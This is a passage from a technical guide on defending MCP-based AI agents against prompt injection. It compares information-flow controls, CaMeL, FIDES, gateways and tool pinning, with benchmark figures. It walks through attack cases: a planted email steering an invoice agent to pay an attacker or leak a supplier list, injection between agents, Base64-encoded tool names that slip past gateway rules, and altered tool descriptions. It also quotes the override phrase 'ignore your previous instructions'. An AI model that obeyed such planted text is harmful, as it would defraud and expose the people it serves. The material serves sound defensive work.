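Human review of the initial rules and every expansion of them reduced successful attacks to zero on AgentDojo. But Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never approve unrestricted payments or a malicious recipient, which was far from true of Yan's participants.

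Generated rules can also be wrong from the start. Most failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous instructions can produce rules that are too broad, and that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within what the task needs. They excluded two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, which steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel.

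The invoice task is ambiguous in this way because the instruction to pay invoices that match a purchase order contains no account numbers. The first rules might well allow payments to any account. After reading the planted email, the model could propose restricting payments to the attacker's account. The solver would classify this as a reduction in permissions, and Progent would apply it without human approval.

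*ActGov* (September 2026) also lets the model only propose rules, and tests each proposal before adopting it. The model learns from legitimate tasks, which reveal rules that are too strict, and from successful attacks, which reveal missing ones. The rules can also depend on where an argument came from, so they could treat an account number from an outside email differently from one in the company's records. But a rule added in response to a successful attack comes too late to protect the first victim.

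The invoice company could use generated rules in the host application to remove tools and recipients that a task doesn't need. The payment rule should stay in the finance server, written by a person and tested with the three payments in the table. A payment should go through only if both sets of rules allow it.

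## Limiting what a series of permitted calls can do

The payment rule does not stop the agent from following the planted email's other instruction, which was to send the supplier list to an outside address. The agent is allowed to read the list and to send mail, and doing one after the other leaks the list.

Suppose the employee also asks the agent to tell a supplier, Brandt, when its invoice will be paid. The agent reads the supplier list to find Brandt's address and sends an email. A check applied to one call at a time can hardly distinguish this from the attack. In both cases, the file server receives a request for the list, and the mail server receives a message from the right agent to an outside address. An attachment might look suspicious, but the model could just as easily put a summary of the list in the message text. The recipient rule would hold a message to a stranger, but not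 one to an existing contact whose mailbox the attacker controls.

In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term "permission laundering" for a series of permitted calls that together do something that shouldn't be allowed. This can happen without an attacker. In their example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, combines it with public figures, summarises the result and emails the summary to a distribution list. Every call is permitted, but together they send out salary data that should have stayed inside the company.

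To prevent this, some software has to carry information from the first call to the second.

### Session budgets

A session budget records whether the agent has read anything marked as sensitive. Once it has, the enforcement point refuses every call that sends data out of the company until the task ends. This blocks the call prompted by the planted message, even if the model rewords the list, because the rule does not depend on the content being sent.

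For the same reason, it blocks the email to Brandt, even though that email contains only a date. The invoice agent reads supplier records for almost every invoice, so a session budget would almost ban it from writing to suppliers. A session budget suits agents that rarely send anything out after handling sensitive data.

### Capabilities that narrow as calls are chained

A capability here is a permission attached to a piece of data. In ChainCaps, a proxy for MCP traffic, every value has a set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool combines values, the proxy works out the set for the result:

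B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Each value has a set of destinations it may be sent to. When a tool produces an output, the output's set is the intersection of its inputs' sets and the widest set allowed for anything that tool produces. Before an outgoing call, the proxy checks that the destination is in the set of every value that contributed to the call. An intersection can only remove destinations, so no series of calls can send data somewhere its source was never allowed to go.

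The company could allow the supplier list to reach only accounts staff, and allow Brandt's own record to reach Brandt as well. In principle, this is more precise than a session budget, but the proxy can't observe which parts of its input a model used to write a message. ChainCaps therefore allows the model's output to go only to destinations permitted for everything the model has read. If the agent has read the whole list, the proxy blocks the email to Brandt, even if it contains only Brandt's own record. Starting afresh for each task reduced the rate of such mistakes in difficult legitimate scenarios from 45% to 20%.

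Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks with five models. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25%–68%, depending on the model, to 0%–4.8%. The agents still completed 96%–100% of legitimate tasks. The attacks that still succeeded mostly used scripts and shell commands, whose effects the proxy couldn't fully observe.

ChainCaps's results depend heavily on the manifests, the files that describe what each tool reads and where it can send data. In one comparison, it blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests. With naive manifests, it blocked 27.3% of attacks, and the agents completed only half of the legitimate tasks.

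### Labels on data

Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define a label with two parts. The integrity part, *i*, is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality part, *R*, can be the set of people who may read the data. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the label

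(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where i₁ ⊔ i₂ is U if either input is U. The result is readable only by people who could read both inputs.

The policy engine makes two checks before a call. The integrity check allows a call with consequences only if its label is T. The confidentiality check allows a message to recipients P only if P ⊆ R, where R is the set of readers already permitted to see the contents.

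For the invoice agent, the labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier list | Trusted | Employee, accounts colleagues |
| Email from Brandt | Untrusted | Employee, Brandt |
| Date of Brandt's payment | Trusted | Employee, accounts colleagues, Brandt |

The planted message fails the confidentiality check because the attacker isn't allowed to read the supplier list. It also fails the integrity check because the decision to send it came from an untrusted email. The message to Brandt passes because it contains only the payment date, which Brandt is allowed to read.

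It passes only if the software labels each value separately. A simpler system has one label for the whole conversation. Once the agent had read both the supplier list and Brandt's email, that label would mark everything as untrusted and readable only by the employee. The agent could then no longer write to Brandt, or even send the list to a colleague in accounts.

| Message | Session budget | One label for the conversation | A label for each value |
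|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier list to the attacker | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Payment date to Brandt | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Supplier list to an accounts colleague | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

So information-flow control with coarse labels can be even stricter than a session budget.

### Leaks stopped and work refused

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, compared several of these remedies in a benchmark published in June and revised in November. It starts from eight security invariants, conditions that should hold for every call even when the model obeys an attacker:

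1. A tool's description never grants permission.
2. A user's approval can't replace a missing permission.
3. Trusted software works out which resource a call will actually reach, whatever the caller says.
4. A permission belongs to an identified caller, who may be someone's delegate.
5. A permission covers particular tools and resources, and it can expire or be revoked.
6. When data moves through an explicit transfer, the system checks both the source and the destination.
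7. Every refusal leaves a record of that particular attempt.
8. Requests follow the current protocol rules, and an approval works once, for one request.

Liu tested five controllers with 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. Liu's own system, HCP, records every task and the data each task holds. The gateway enforces the same invariants as HCP with separate, simpler code.

| Controller | Attacks that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate workflows completed, of 25 |
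|---|---|---|
| Connection only | 18 | 25 |
| Connection checks, with every approval granted | 11 | 24 |
| Connection checks, with every approval declined | 3 | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway | 0 | 25 |

One more attack had an inconclusive result when every approval was declined. The perfect scores are unsurprising, because Liu built the attacks around the invariants. An ordinary gateway did as well as a specialised system, which is a more useful finding.

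A further experiment with real MCP servers included handles, which are references that let an agent move data without reading it. With a pipe, the agent passes a handle to the destination tool, and the controller checks both ends. With a sealed read, a request for sensitive data returns only a handle, so the model never receives the text.

The table counts the outcomes for six forbidden actions and five legitimate workflows. It excludes the browser tests and one test that applied only to handles. The last column gives the time, measured over two runs, that the checks added to a file copy that took 2.28 milliseconds without them.

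| Controller | Forbidden actions stopped, of 6 | Legitimate workflows refused, of 5 | Added milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, each call alone | 1 | 0 | 0.03–0.10 |
| HCP, each call alone | 1 | 0 | 0.26–0.31 |
| Gateway with session budget | 4 | 3 | 0.05–0.16 |
| ChainCaps | 4 | 3 | 7.18–7.76 |
| Gateway with pipes | 3 | 0 | 0.10–0.13 |
| HCP with pipes | 3 | 0 | 0.17–0.29 |
| Gateway with sealed reads | 3 | 0 | 0.14–0.17 |
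| HCP with sealed reads | 3 | 0 | 0.17–0.20 |

Checking each call on its own stopped a write to a forbidden file but let secrets go to any permitted destination. The session budget and ChainCaps stopped those leaks, but they also refused to send an unrelated note after a sensitive read, the same problem as with the email to Brandt. ChainCaps was no more precise than the budget in this test.

Handles stopped the leaks without blocking legitimate work, but they failed when the caller already had the secret as plain text. Sealed reads also keep sensitive data from users who have a good reason to see it, a drawback Liu measured separately. Every controller leaked secrets whose labels were missing or wrong.

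None of these controls adds enough delay to rule it out. The ChainCaps figure includes analysis inside its own server, and Jiang and colleagues measured 0.13 milliseconds per call for their proxy. By comparison, one request to GPT-6.1 Sol took 4.6 seconds in Liu's tests with live models. Memory use needs more attention, since HCP's grew by 7.7 MB over 1,000 workflows, compared with 0.7 MB for the gateway.

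Those live tests used 24 tasks from AgentDojo. GPT-6.1 Sol never attempted an attacker's goal. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached four such goals without checks and none with either controller. Between them, the two controllers blocked all ten of its attempts. Three other models made no attempts in a follow-up. In the follow-up runs without planted text, these models completed 68 of 69 tasks when nothing checked their calls, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP. The controllers permitted only the writes in the benchmark's reference solutions, and nearly all the writes they refused differed from those in substance, for example by using a different date. Real users rarely specify a task that exactly, so a company would have to write looser permissions.

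### CaMeL and FIDES

A model that receives only a handle to hidden data can't match an invoice to an order, so two designs from 2025 give the data to a second model that has no tools.

CaMeL comes from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
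2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step requires reading an email, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which can return an answer but can't call tools.
3. The interpreter records which data each value came from and checks the policy before each tool call.

For the invoice task, the program might be:

```
mail = read_invoice_email()
bill = quarantined_model("Find the order number and amount", mail)
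order = get_order(bill.order_number)
create_payment(order.account, bill.amount)
```

The planted email can't add a line that sends the supplier list, because the program was complete before any model read the email. But it can still change a value the program uses. If the program took the account number from the email, the quarantined model might return the attacker's number. Willison's two-model design from 2023 had this flaw. CaMeL addresses it with policies that depend on where a value came from, so the company could forbid payments to any account number taken from an email.

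Later tests confirm that CaMeL protects against attacks, but they found lower task completion rates than first reported. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives its early completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. On new attacks in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% and completed 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, another defence in that test, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. For low-risk work, many companies would prefer to complete more tasks even if more attacks succeeded, but not for payments.

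CaMeL lowers task completion less when it runs on stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a test of industrial maintenance work, but a drop of 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model commits to a plan before seeing any data, and some tasks turn out to need another step. Nearly all defences with near-perfect scores on older tests struggled on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark built around tasks like these.

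CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first two agents safely treated an instruction planted in the database as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose privileged model read the request as a user's instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channel. The interpreter can still miss cases where data affects a value indirectly, by determining which branch of a program runs.

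Implementation details also matter. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to agents that run shell commands and found no measurable security gain, though this result applies only to that adaptation.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible because the model chooses each call after seeing the last result. If a result has a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it, which gives the conversation the stricter label. FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which limits an attacker's influence to one bit.

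On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks. Once the policy engine checked labels, no attacks succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES, so the labels and policies provide the protection, while FIDES's variables preserve the agent's usefulness.

| Tasks completed without attacks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
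|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But many of the banking refusals were intentional. In those tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy blocked payments caused by an untrusted file.

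The invoice agent also routinely uses untrusted data, since every invoice comes from outside the company. A policy that required every argument to be trusted would block all its payments. The company could instead require the decision to pay and the account number to come from trusted data, and accept an amount from the invoice if the payment rule confirms it against the order.

### Labels that disappear or spread

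A model's output doesn't show which source each sentence came from. If software labels sensitive data by recognising its wording, a paraphrase of a supplier list loses its label. If it instead gives each output the labels of everything the model has read, the labels spread until the agent can do very little. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) found that FIDES-style labelling wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases in which no data had flowed, and missed 23 of 40 in which data had affected an action indirectly. The paper's own tracker wrongly flagged one case and missed three, but its developers had designed the test.

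*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to an output and drops the labels that came from the others. It removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. That miss rate may be tolerable for a supplier's delivery address, but probably not for bank details. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the broad labels and adds a checker that compares each outgoing message with the records it might have come from. The checker can catch a paraphrase, and it might let the email to Brandt through.

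Someone must also be able to relax a label when there is a good reason. ChainCaps accepts a signed token that permits one particular transfer once. Microsoft's rule for Teams messages triggers a user prompt when an untrusted conversation would reveal data to new people. The prompt lists those people, which is better than only asking "allow this call?".

Microsoft has released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that once untrusted text enters a conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that text. FIDES also treats data from any unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgot to label the file server would leave the supplier list unprotected. Companies that use FIDES should label every tool before giving the agent any way to send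 data out.

### Connecting MCP requests without a session

All these controls need a record of earlier calls, but MCP no longer has sessions to attach it to. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* puts labels in the `_meta` field of each tool call and result. The host application updates the conversation's label after every result and attaches it to the next call, so the server or gateway that checks the call doesn't need to store anything between calls.

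GitHub's MCP server can already return such labels, and Microsoft has published an experimental gateway that adds them for other servers. For each tool, someone has to describe the format of its results, write a function that assigns labels, and choose a policy. The labels aren't part of the MCP standard, though Microsoft plans to propose them.

A check that uses these labels depends on the host application to report them accurately. A gateway could keep its own record for each task, linked to the user in the access token, but the model must not be able to start a new task. Otherwise, planted text could get the model to start one, which would clear the record while the supplier list was still in the conversation. The host application should start a new task only when the user does, and should clear the conversation at the same time.

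The invoice company can start more simply by having its file server normally return only the record for the supplier on the invoice, so that a session budget is needed only when the agent reads the full list. The agent could then read Brandt's record and write to Brandt, and the recipient rule would still cover messages to strangers.

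## Running a gateway for MCP traffic

A company with a single invoice agent can put most of its rules in the finance server and the mail service. With thirty agents and ten remote servers, it would have to write many of the same rules repeatedly, whereas a gateway lets it write them once. The gateway acts as a server to each MCP client and as a client to each MCP server, so it can read, change or block the messages between them.

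### The path of a tool call

Suppose the company puts its mail and finance servers behind a gateway, and the employee asks the agent to pay an invoice for €3,200.

1. The client asks the gateway for its tools and sends an access token that has the gateway as its audience. The gateway checks the token, and does so again on every later request.
2. The gateway looks up which servers this employee and agent may use. It finds the mail and finance servers, but not the one for personnel records.
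3. It combines the tool lists of those servers and removes the tools this caller may not use. In a design from Red Hat (2025), one component writes the permitted tools into a signed token, and another verifies the signature and filters the list.
4. The model proposes the payment and the client sends the call. The gateway evaluates the rule for `create_payment`. If the rule refuses, the gateway returns an error and the finance server never receives the call.
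5. If the rule allows the payment, the gateway replaces the agent's token with a credential for the finance server and forwards the call.
6. The gateway inspects the result, for example to remove bank details, and returns it to the client.
7. It logs the employee, the agent, the tool, the arguments and the decision. It logs refused calls too.

A gateway can save work by storing the result of a token check, but Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, points out that a revoked token then keeps working until the stored result expires. If results are stored for 60 seconds, an agent could make quite a few payments in that time. Some gateways also strip unfamiliar headers from replies. If a gateway removes `WWW-Authenticate`, the client doesn't receive the name of the scope it lacks, and the employee sees only that the payment failed.

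### Keeping credentials at the gateway

Without a gateway, companies often copy keys for models and MCP servers into each agent's settings file on every laptop. Anyone who gets one of these files has all the keys in it. Tuskira's open-source AI Agent Gateway instead keeps the real credentials in an encrypted store and attaches them only to calls it has allowed (Pogorelec, *AI Agent Gateway*, 2026).

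Planted text can't get an agent to reveal a key it has never held. The company can also replace a key in one place. And if the agent finds the finance server's address and tries to call it directly, it has nothing to log in with, unless an old copy of the key is still on the laptop. The company should therefore replace the keys after moving them to a gateway.

The obvious drawback is that one machine now holds all the keys. Encryption protects keys on a stolen disk or backup, but it does little against someone who controls the running gateway, since the gateway has to decrypt the keys to use them. Some products have not encrypted them at all. In February, Zero Day Initiative (2026), which publishes security flaws after reporting them to the supplier, described a version of Docker Desktop whose MCP configuration stored credentials as plain text, where another program on the same computer could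 read them. Docker replied that the flaw affected only a beta version.

If a gateway uses one finance credential for everybody, the finance server can't tell which employee made a request. The gateway can also become a confused deputy, just as an MCP server can. It should obtain a separate token for each employee wherever the server behind it supports this.

The agent also still holds a key or token for the gateway, which is worth stealing. In Tuskira's product, a profile lists the tools an agent may use. A key with no profile attached lets the caller choose any profile by naming it in a header, so a key intended for a job with one tool could give access to many more. Pogorelec advises binding every key to a profile. The demonstration set-up also stores the text of model requests and replies, up to 1 MiB each, which for the invoice agent would include bank details. One setting turns this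 storage off.

### What the July revision changed for gateways

Under earlier versions of MCP, the gateway had to send every request in a session to the server instance that held that session. Since July 2026, any instance can handle any request, and a company can run several copies of the gateway. This makes some controls harder to apply. For example, a gateway that applies a session budget has to keep its record in a store that all the copies share, because the agent might read the supplier list through one copy and send an email through another.

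InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* notes that an approval now takes two requests. The gateway should apply its rules to the second request as if it were new, because the employee may have taken an hour to answer and an administrator could have withdrawn the agent's rights in the meantime.

The revision also put some information in headers, where a gateway can read it easily. These include `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` and copies of any arguments that a server's developers have marked. In an example from the Model Context Protocol specification, a database tool's `region` argument appears as `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`. A gateway can then use the kind of rule that companies already apply to web traffic to limit each tool to ten calls a minute, for example, or to keep a test system away from European data.

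These headers can carry only whole numbers, text and true-or-false values. A payment of €4,800 could be included, but €4,800.50 would probably use the general number type, which the specification does not permit. Developers should also keep passwords and personal data out of the headers, according to the proposal that introduced them, because the values are visible to every intermediary and in its logs. The Model Context Protocol project accepted that proposal before the release. Supplier account numbers should probably be left out too.

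Old clients and servers will be around for some time. Sun (2026), in *Safely Rolling Out the July 28 MCP Update with agentgateway*, kept old and new clients working at a single address during a migration, though the old session rules still caused errors. When Sun sent a tenth of the traffic to an upgraded server, 20 of 100 calls from an old-style test client failed because a follow-up request reached a server that had no record of the session. Unlike a normal client, the test client didn't retry.

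### Authorizing on headers alone

According to the Model Context Protocol release post, gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". Google (2026), which helped design the headers, makes the narrower and safer claim that gateways can route, rate-limit and audit traffic without reading the body.

The server acts on the body, so a header is reliable only if something checks it against the body. A server that follows the July revision must reject a mismatch with status code 400 and error `-32020` (`HeaderMismatch`). Planted text can't cause a mismatch on its own, because an ordinary client copies the headers from the body. But a modified client could cause one, as could any program that writes its own requests using the agent's stolen token.

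In several common situations, no server makes that comparison for the gateway:

| Situation | Who compares header and body | What the gateway should do |
|---|---|---|
| The server follows the July revision | The server | Test the server, then use headers for simple rules |
| The client or server uses an older version | Nobody | Read the body, or refuse the request |
| The gateway passes the call to a local server over standard input | Nobody, because the headers are gone | Compare them itself |
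| The gateway rewrites the headers from the body | The server, but only after the mismatch has disappeared | Compare them before rewriting |
| The rule needs an argument that has no header | Nobody can | Read the body |

The specification recommends that a gateway which relies on headers check the protocol version of each request and refuse old versions. This is necessary but doesn't prove that the server behind the gateway compares the header with the body. A company can test this by sending a call that names one harmless tool in the header and another in the body. If the server carries out the call, the gateway must compare them itself. Tests should look for error code `-32020`, because the original proposal used `-32001` and some documentation still gives the old number.

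A call can get past a badly written rule even when its header matches its body. Clients use Base64, a way of writing any data in plain letters and digits, for names that contain unusual characters. The specification doesn't require servers to refuse a Base64 name that didn't need encoding. If a gateway blocks the literal text `create_payment` but never decodes the header, a hostile client could encode the name to get past it, and the header would still match the body when the server checked. A similar gap appears when a call omits an argument, because the matching header is then missing too and the server may fill in a default. A rule that refuses one region would let that call through, even if the default is that region. A gateway can close both gaps by listing what it permits and refusing everything else.

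Another weakness of copied arguments is that the model generates them. If planted text leads the model to request another customer's data, the header will accurately show that customer's number. The Model Context Protocol proposal says intermediaries "MUST NOT treat these values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions", so the gateway still has to check whether the user may access that customer's data.

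Reading the body takes little time. In Liu's benchmark, a gateway's checks on individual calls added at most a tenth of a millisecond. The gateway has to decrypt the traffic even to read the headers, since HTTPS encrypts them along with the body. A company can reasonably use headers to limit the number of calls or to block an entire tool, but for the payment rule, the gateway has to read the body and look up the purchase order.

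### Tool lists in a shared cache

Servers must now state how long a tool list stays fresh, in the `ttlMs` field, and who may share it, in `cacheScope`. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a gateway may give a "public" list to any user but must cache "private" lists separately for each authorization context, so a different access token needs a different cache.

A cache can return the wrong tool list even when the server has marked its list correctly. For example, the finance server might offer the same twelve tools to everybody and mark the list "public", and the gateway might then remove eight of them for the invoice agent. If the gateway forwards the shortened list still marked "public", a cache between the gateway and the clients could give an administrator's list to an intern, or the reverse. A gateway that filters a list must therefore change the mark to "private". It can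 still store the complete list for its own use, as long as it filters each copy it sends out.

An intern who receives the wrong tool list learns the names and descriptions of some tools but still can't call them, provided the gateway checks each call. A `resources/read` response can cause a more serious leak because it contains actual data and can also be marked "public". If the company offered supplier records this way with that mark, a shared cache could serve them to anyone.

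*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind these fields, is ambiguous about a missing `cacheScope`. It says in one place that a missing value means "public" and in another that the field is required because no default is safe. Gateways should treat a missing value as "private". The official Python development kit marks every result "private" with a lifetime of zero unless the developer chooses otherwise (Model Context Protocol, *Caching hints*), so most mistakes will come from developers who change these defaults to improve speed. Körbächer wants companies to treat a wrong `cacheScope` as a security bug, which seems right.

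### Flat and hierarchical tool lists

A gateway also determines how the model finds its tools. A flat gateway gives the model every tool at once, while a hierarchical gateway gives it a few search tools for finding the others as needed. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four flat gateways with three hierarchical ones.

The main experiment used 450 simulated tasks in customer management, finance and travel. A third were ordinary tasks, a third had a malicious instruction in the user's own request, and a third had one in a tool or in the data a tool returned. To imitate a large company, the researchers added up to 1,500 real tool descriptions that had nothing to do with the task. These are the averages for GPT-5.4:

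| Measure | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, no added tools | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, 1,500 added tools | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Attacks through the user's request that succeeded | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Attacks through tools or data that succeeded | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| Tokens per turn, no added tools | 8,300 | 9,100 |
| Tokens per turn, 1,500 added tools | 233,300 | 12,600 |
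| Time per task, no added tools | 20.8 s | 30.1 s |
| Time per task, 1,500 added tools | 64.1 s | 38.7 s |

The attack figures are for runs without added tools.

Flat and hierarchical gateways differ most clearly in token use. A flat gateway sends every tool description to the model on every turn, so token use grows with the number of tools, whichever model the company uses. Hierarchical gateways became faster than flat ones somewhere between 500 and 1,000 added tools. The differences in task success are small, and each figure comes from a single run.

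The security advantage is narrower than the table suggests, because it appeared almost entirely in attacks planted in tools. For instructions planted in returned data, such as the email to the invoice agent, the two types of gateway stayed within about three percentage points of each other. Even among the hierarchical gateways, the success rate of attacks through tools ranged from about 20% with Bifrost to 41% with Enkrypt. Bifrost shortens tool descriptions, which often cut off the planted text before the model could read it. This is more luck than defence, because an attacker could put the instruction in the part that remains.

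With the weaker GPT-5.1 and the same surrounding software, hierarchical gateways completed only 47.5% of ordinary tasks, while flat ones completed 75.3%. Enkrypt fell to 23.3% because the model skipped the search and called tools that didn't exist. Its attack rate was also very low, but that is because the agent often failed to complete any task, including an attacker's.

Zheng and colleagues ran every gateway with its default settings, so their results provide little evidence about access rules. A company that filters the tool list by permission has much less need for a hierarchy. The invoice agent needs perhaps ten tools, and a flat list is quicker and easier to review. Hierarchical lists suit a general assistant with hundreds of permitted tools and a strong model.

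### Tool descriptions that change after approval

A tool's description can change after someone at the company has approved it. A month later, for example, the server's owner, or an attacker who has taken over the server, can add a sentence telling the model to copy every invoice to an outside address. The model treats the description as guidance on how to use the tool. If the tool list is marked "public", a shared cache may pass the new text to every client until the cached copy expires.

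A gateway can use pinning to stop a server from changing an approved tool unnoticed. When a person approves a tool, the gateway stores a fingerprint of its complete definition, a short value that changes if any character in the definition does. The gateway recomputes the fingerprint each time it fetches the tool list and withholds the tool if the two fingerprints differ. It must also refuse calls to that tool, since the model may still have the old list in its conversation.

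The fingerprint has to include the arguments and their descriptions, because planted text works just as well there. It should also cover the marks that make clients copy arguments into headers. If a server newly marked the account number, every client would put it in a header, where any intermediary could log it.

In a safer variant, the gateway always sends the approved text, never the server's latest version. The model then can't read a changed description even if the comparison fails. The drawback is that a harmless tool update may cause calls to fail until somebody approves it.

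Pinning depends on a first review of every tool description, which is a lot of reading. The 251 real servers that GatewayBench drew on had 11,118 tools, or about 44 each, so a company with ten such servers would have to review about 440 descriptions. It should first remove the tools nobody needs. Pinning also covers only the text of the description. The finance server could keep the same description of `create_payment` but start sending the money elsewhere, and the fingerprint would still match.

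### Filters for planted instructions

Many gateways can scan tool descriptions and results for text that looks like an instruction to the model. Such a filter would check the planted email after it left the mail server and before the model read it.

Filtering is difficult because an invoice is itself an instruction to pay a certain amount into a certain account, often by a certain date. A filter might catch "ignore your previous instructions", but a sentence such as "please note our new bank details" appears in honest emails as well as fraudulent ones. To tell them apart, the filter would need to check the account against the correct one, which the payment rule already does.

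An attacker can also reword an email until it gets past the filter, either by testing it on their own copy of an open-source filter or, if the filter isn't public, by sending a new version after each failure. PromptArmor, which has a model find and remove planted instructions, let 7.5% of attacks succeed in the tests reported in *The Devil is in the Context*. If each of 20 differently worded emails had that chance independently, at least one would succeed about 79% of the time. Similar emails would tend to fail together, which lowers the figure, but an attacker who learned from the failures would raise it again. Such a filter is useful against careless attackers, but it doesn't justify relaxing any other rule.

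Filters are better at catching data with a fixed format, such as card numbers and access keys. They can also inspect a server's questions to the user and hold back, for example, the mail server's request for a password. A suspected malicious instruction is often worth logging even if the gateway lets the message through, because the security team could see from several similar emails in one morning that someone is attempting an attack.

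### One gateway and one deployment

Agentgateway, created by the networking company Solo.io, handles MCP traffic, requests to models and messages between agents. The Linux Foundation took over the project in August 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025). In June 2026 it joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

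Jausovec (2026), in *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway*, explains that the gateway parses MCP requests, so its rules can refer to tools, target servers and users. The agentgateway documentation gives this example:

```
jwt.sub == "test-user" && mcp.tool.name == "add"
```

The first half of the rule names the user in the access token, and the second half names the tool. The gateway removes tools from the list if the rules don't allow them. For checks that need more information, it can send the call to an outside program, which may change or refuse it. The invoice company could use such a program to look up the purchase order.

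The same gateway can apply ordinary web rules to headers, but these can easily leave a gap, as a sample configuration from Körbächer shows. One route handles requests whose region header begins with "eu-" and rejects any that don't use the July version. A second route accepts all other requests without checking their version. An older client doesn't send the region header, so its requests take the second route and avoid the check. Körbächer describes the version rule as illustrative, but a company that copies it should put the check on both routes.

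By default, agentgateway prefixes each tool's name with its server's name only when several servers share a connection. Sun warns that removing a server can therefore change the names of the remaining tools without notice. A hook on the employee's laptop that blocks `finance_create_payment` would then not block `create_payment`. Sun's configuration keeps the names constant with a single setting.

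MoonPay, a payments company with more than 30 million customers, uses a gateway for its MCP traffic. MoonPay and its supplier, Speakeasy, give this account in the Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry* (September 2026). MoonPay first controlled employees' use of AI in their browsers. Employees then connected assistants directly to email, calendars and messaging through MCP, which the browser controls couldn't detect. The security team had no list of the servers in use and no record of what agents did with them.

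MoonPay tested Speakeasy's gateway for 30 days against criteria it had written in advance, then introduced it across the company. Employees log in through the existing identity provider, and permissions apply to each server, tool and team. The gateway can start in a mode that only logs violations, so a security team can learn what normal use looks like before blocking anything. MoonPay and Speakeasy report that the gateway covers more than 200 MCP servers and 60,000 agent sessions.

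These figures show that a company can route a lot of agent traffic through one gateway without much disruption. Neither company reports how many attacks the gateway stopped or how often it refused legitimate work. Speakeasy blocks unapproved servers by default, but MoonPay lists detection and response policies among its next steps. So far, MoonPay's main gain seems to be a record of what its agents do, which is a sensible start for a company that didn't know which servers its employees were using.

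### Attacks on the gateway

Gateways have faults too, and Docker's has had a serious one. Docker runs software in containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer. It starts each container from an image, a package that can carry descriptive labels. Docker's gateway read one of these labels for a description of an MCP server, but the label could also set which folders the container could open and which user it ran as. The gateway copied those settings into the command that started the container.

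Anyone who built a malicious image could therefore give it access to the whole disk and full administrator rights, and run any code on the victim's computer. Docker's advisory, which the French response team CERT-Renater reproduced in *Argument injection via OCI image label YAML in Docker MCP Gateway* (2026), rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10. The flaw, CVE-2026-55887, affects versions from 0.21.0 up to but not including 0.42.2. The gateway set an option that stops programs in a container from gaining extra privileges, but this did not help because the container had those privileges from the start.

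For the attack to work, the victim had to refer to the malicious image or use a catalogue that included it. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) calls this a remote attack, while Docker's rating classes it as local. Both labels make sense, since an attacker can publish an image from anywhere but the harm begins when the victim's own gateway loads it. Researchers reported the flaw on May 20, and Docker published its advisory on June 16. The corrected gateway takes only descriptive fields from the image label.

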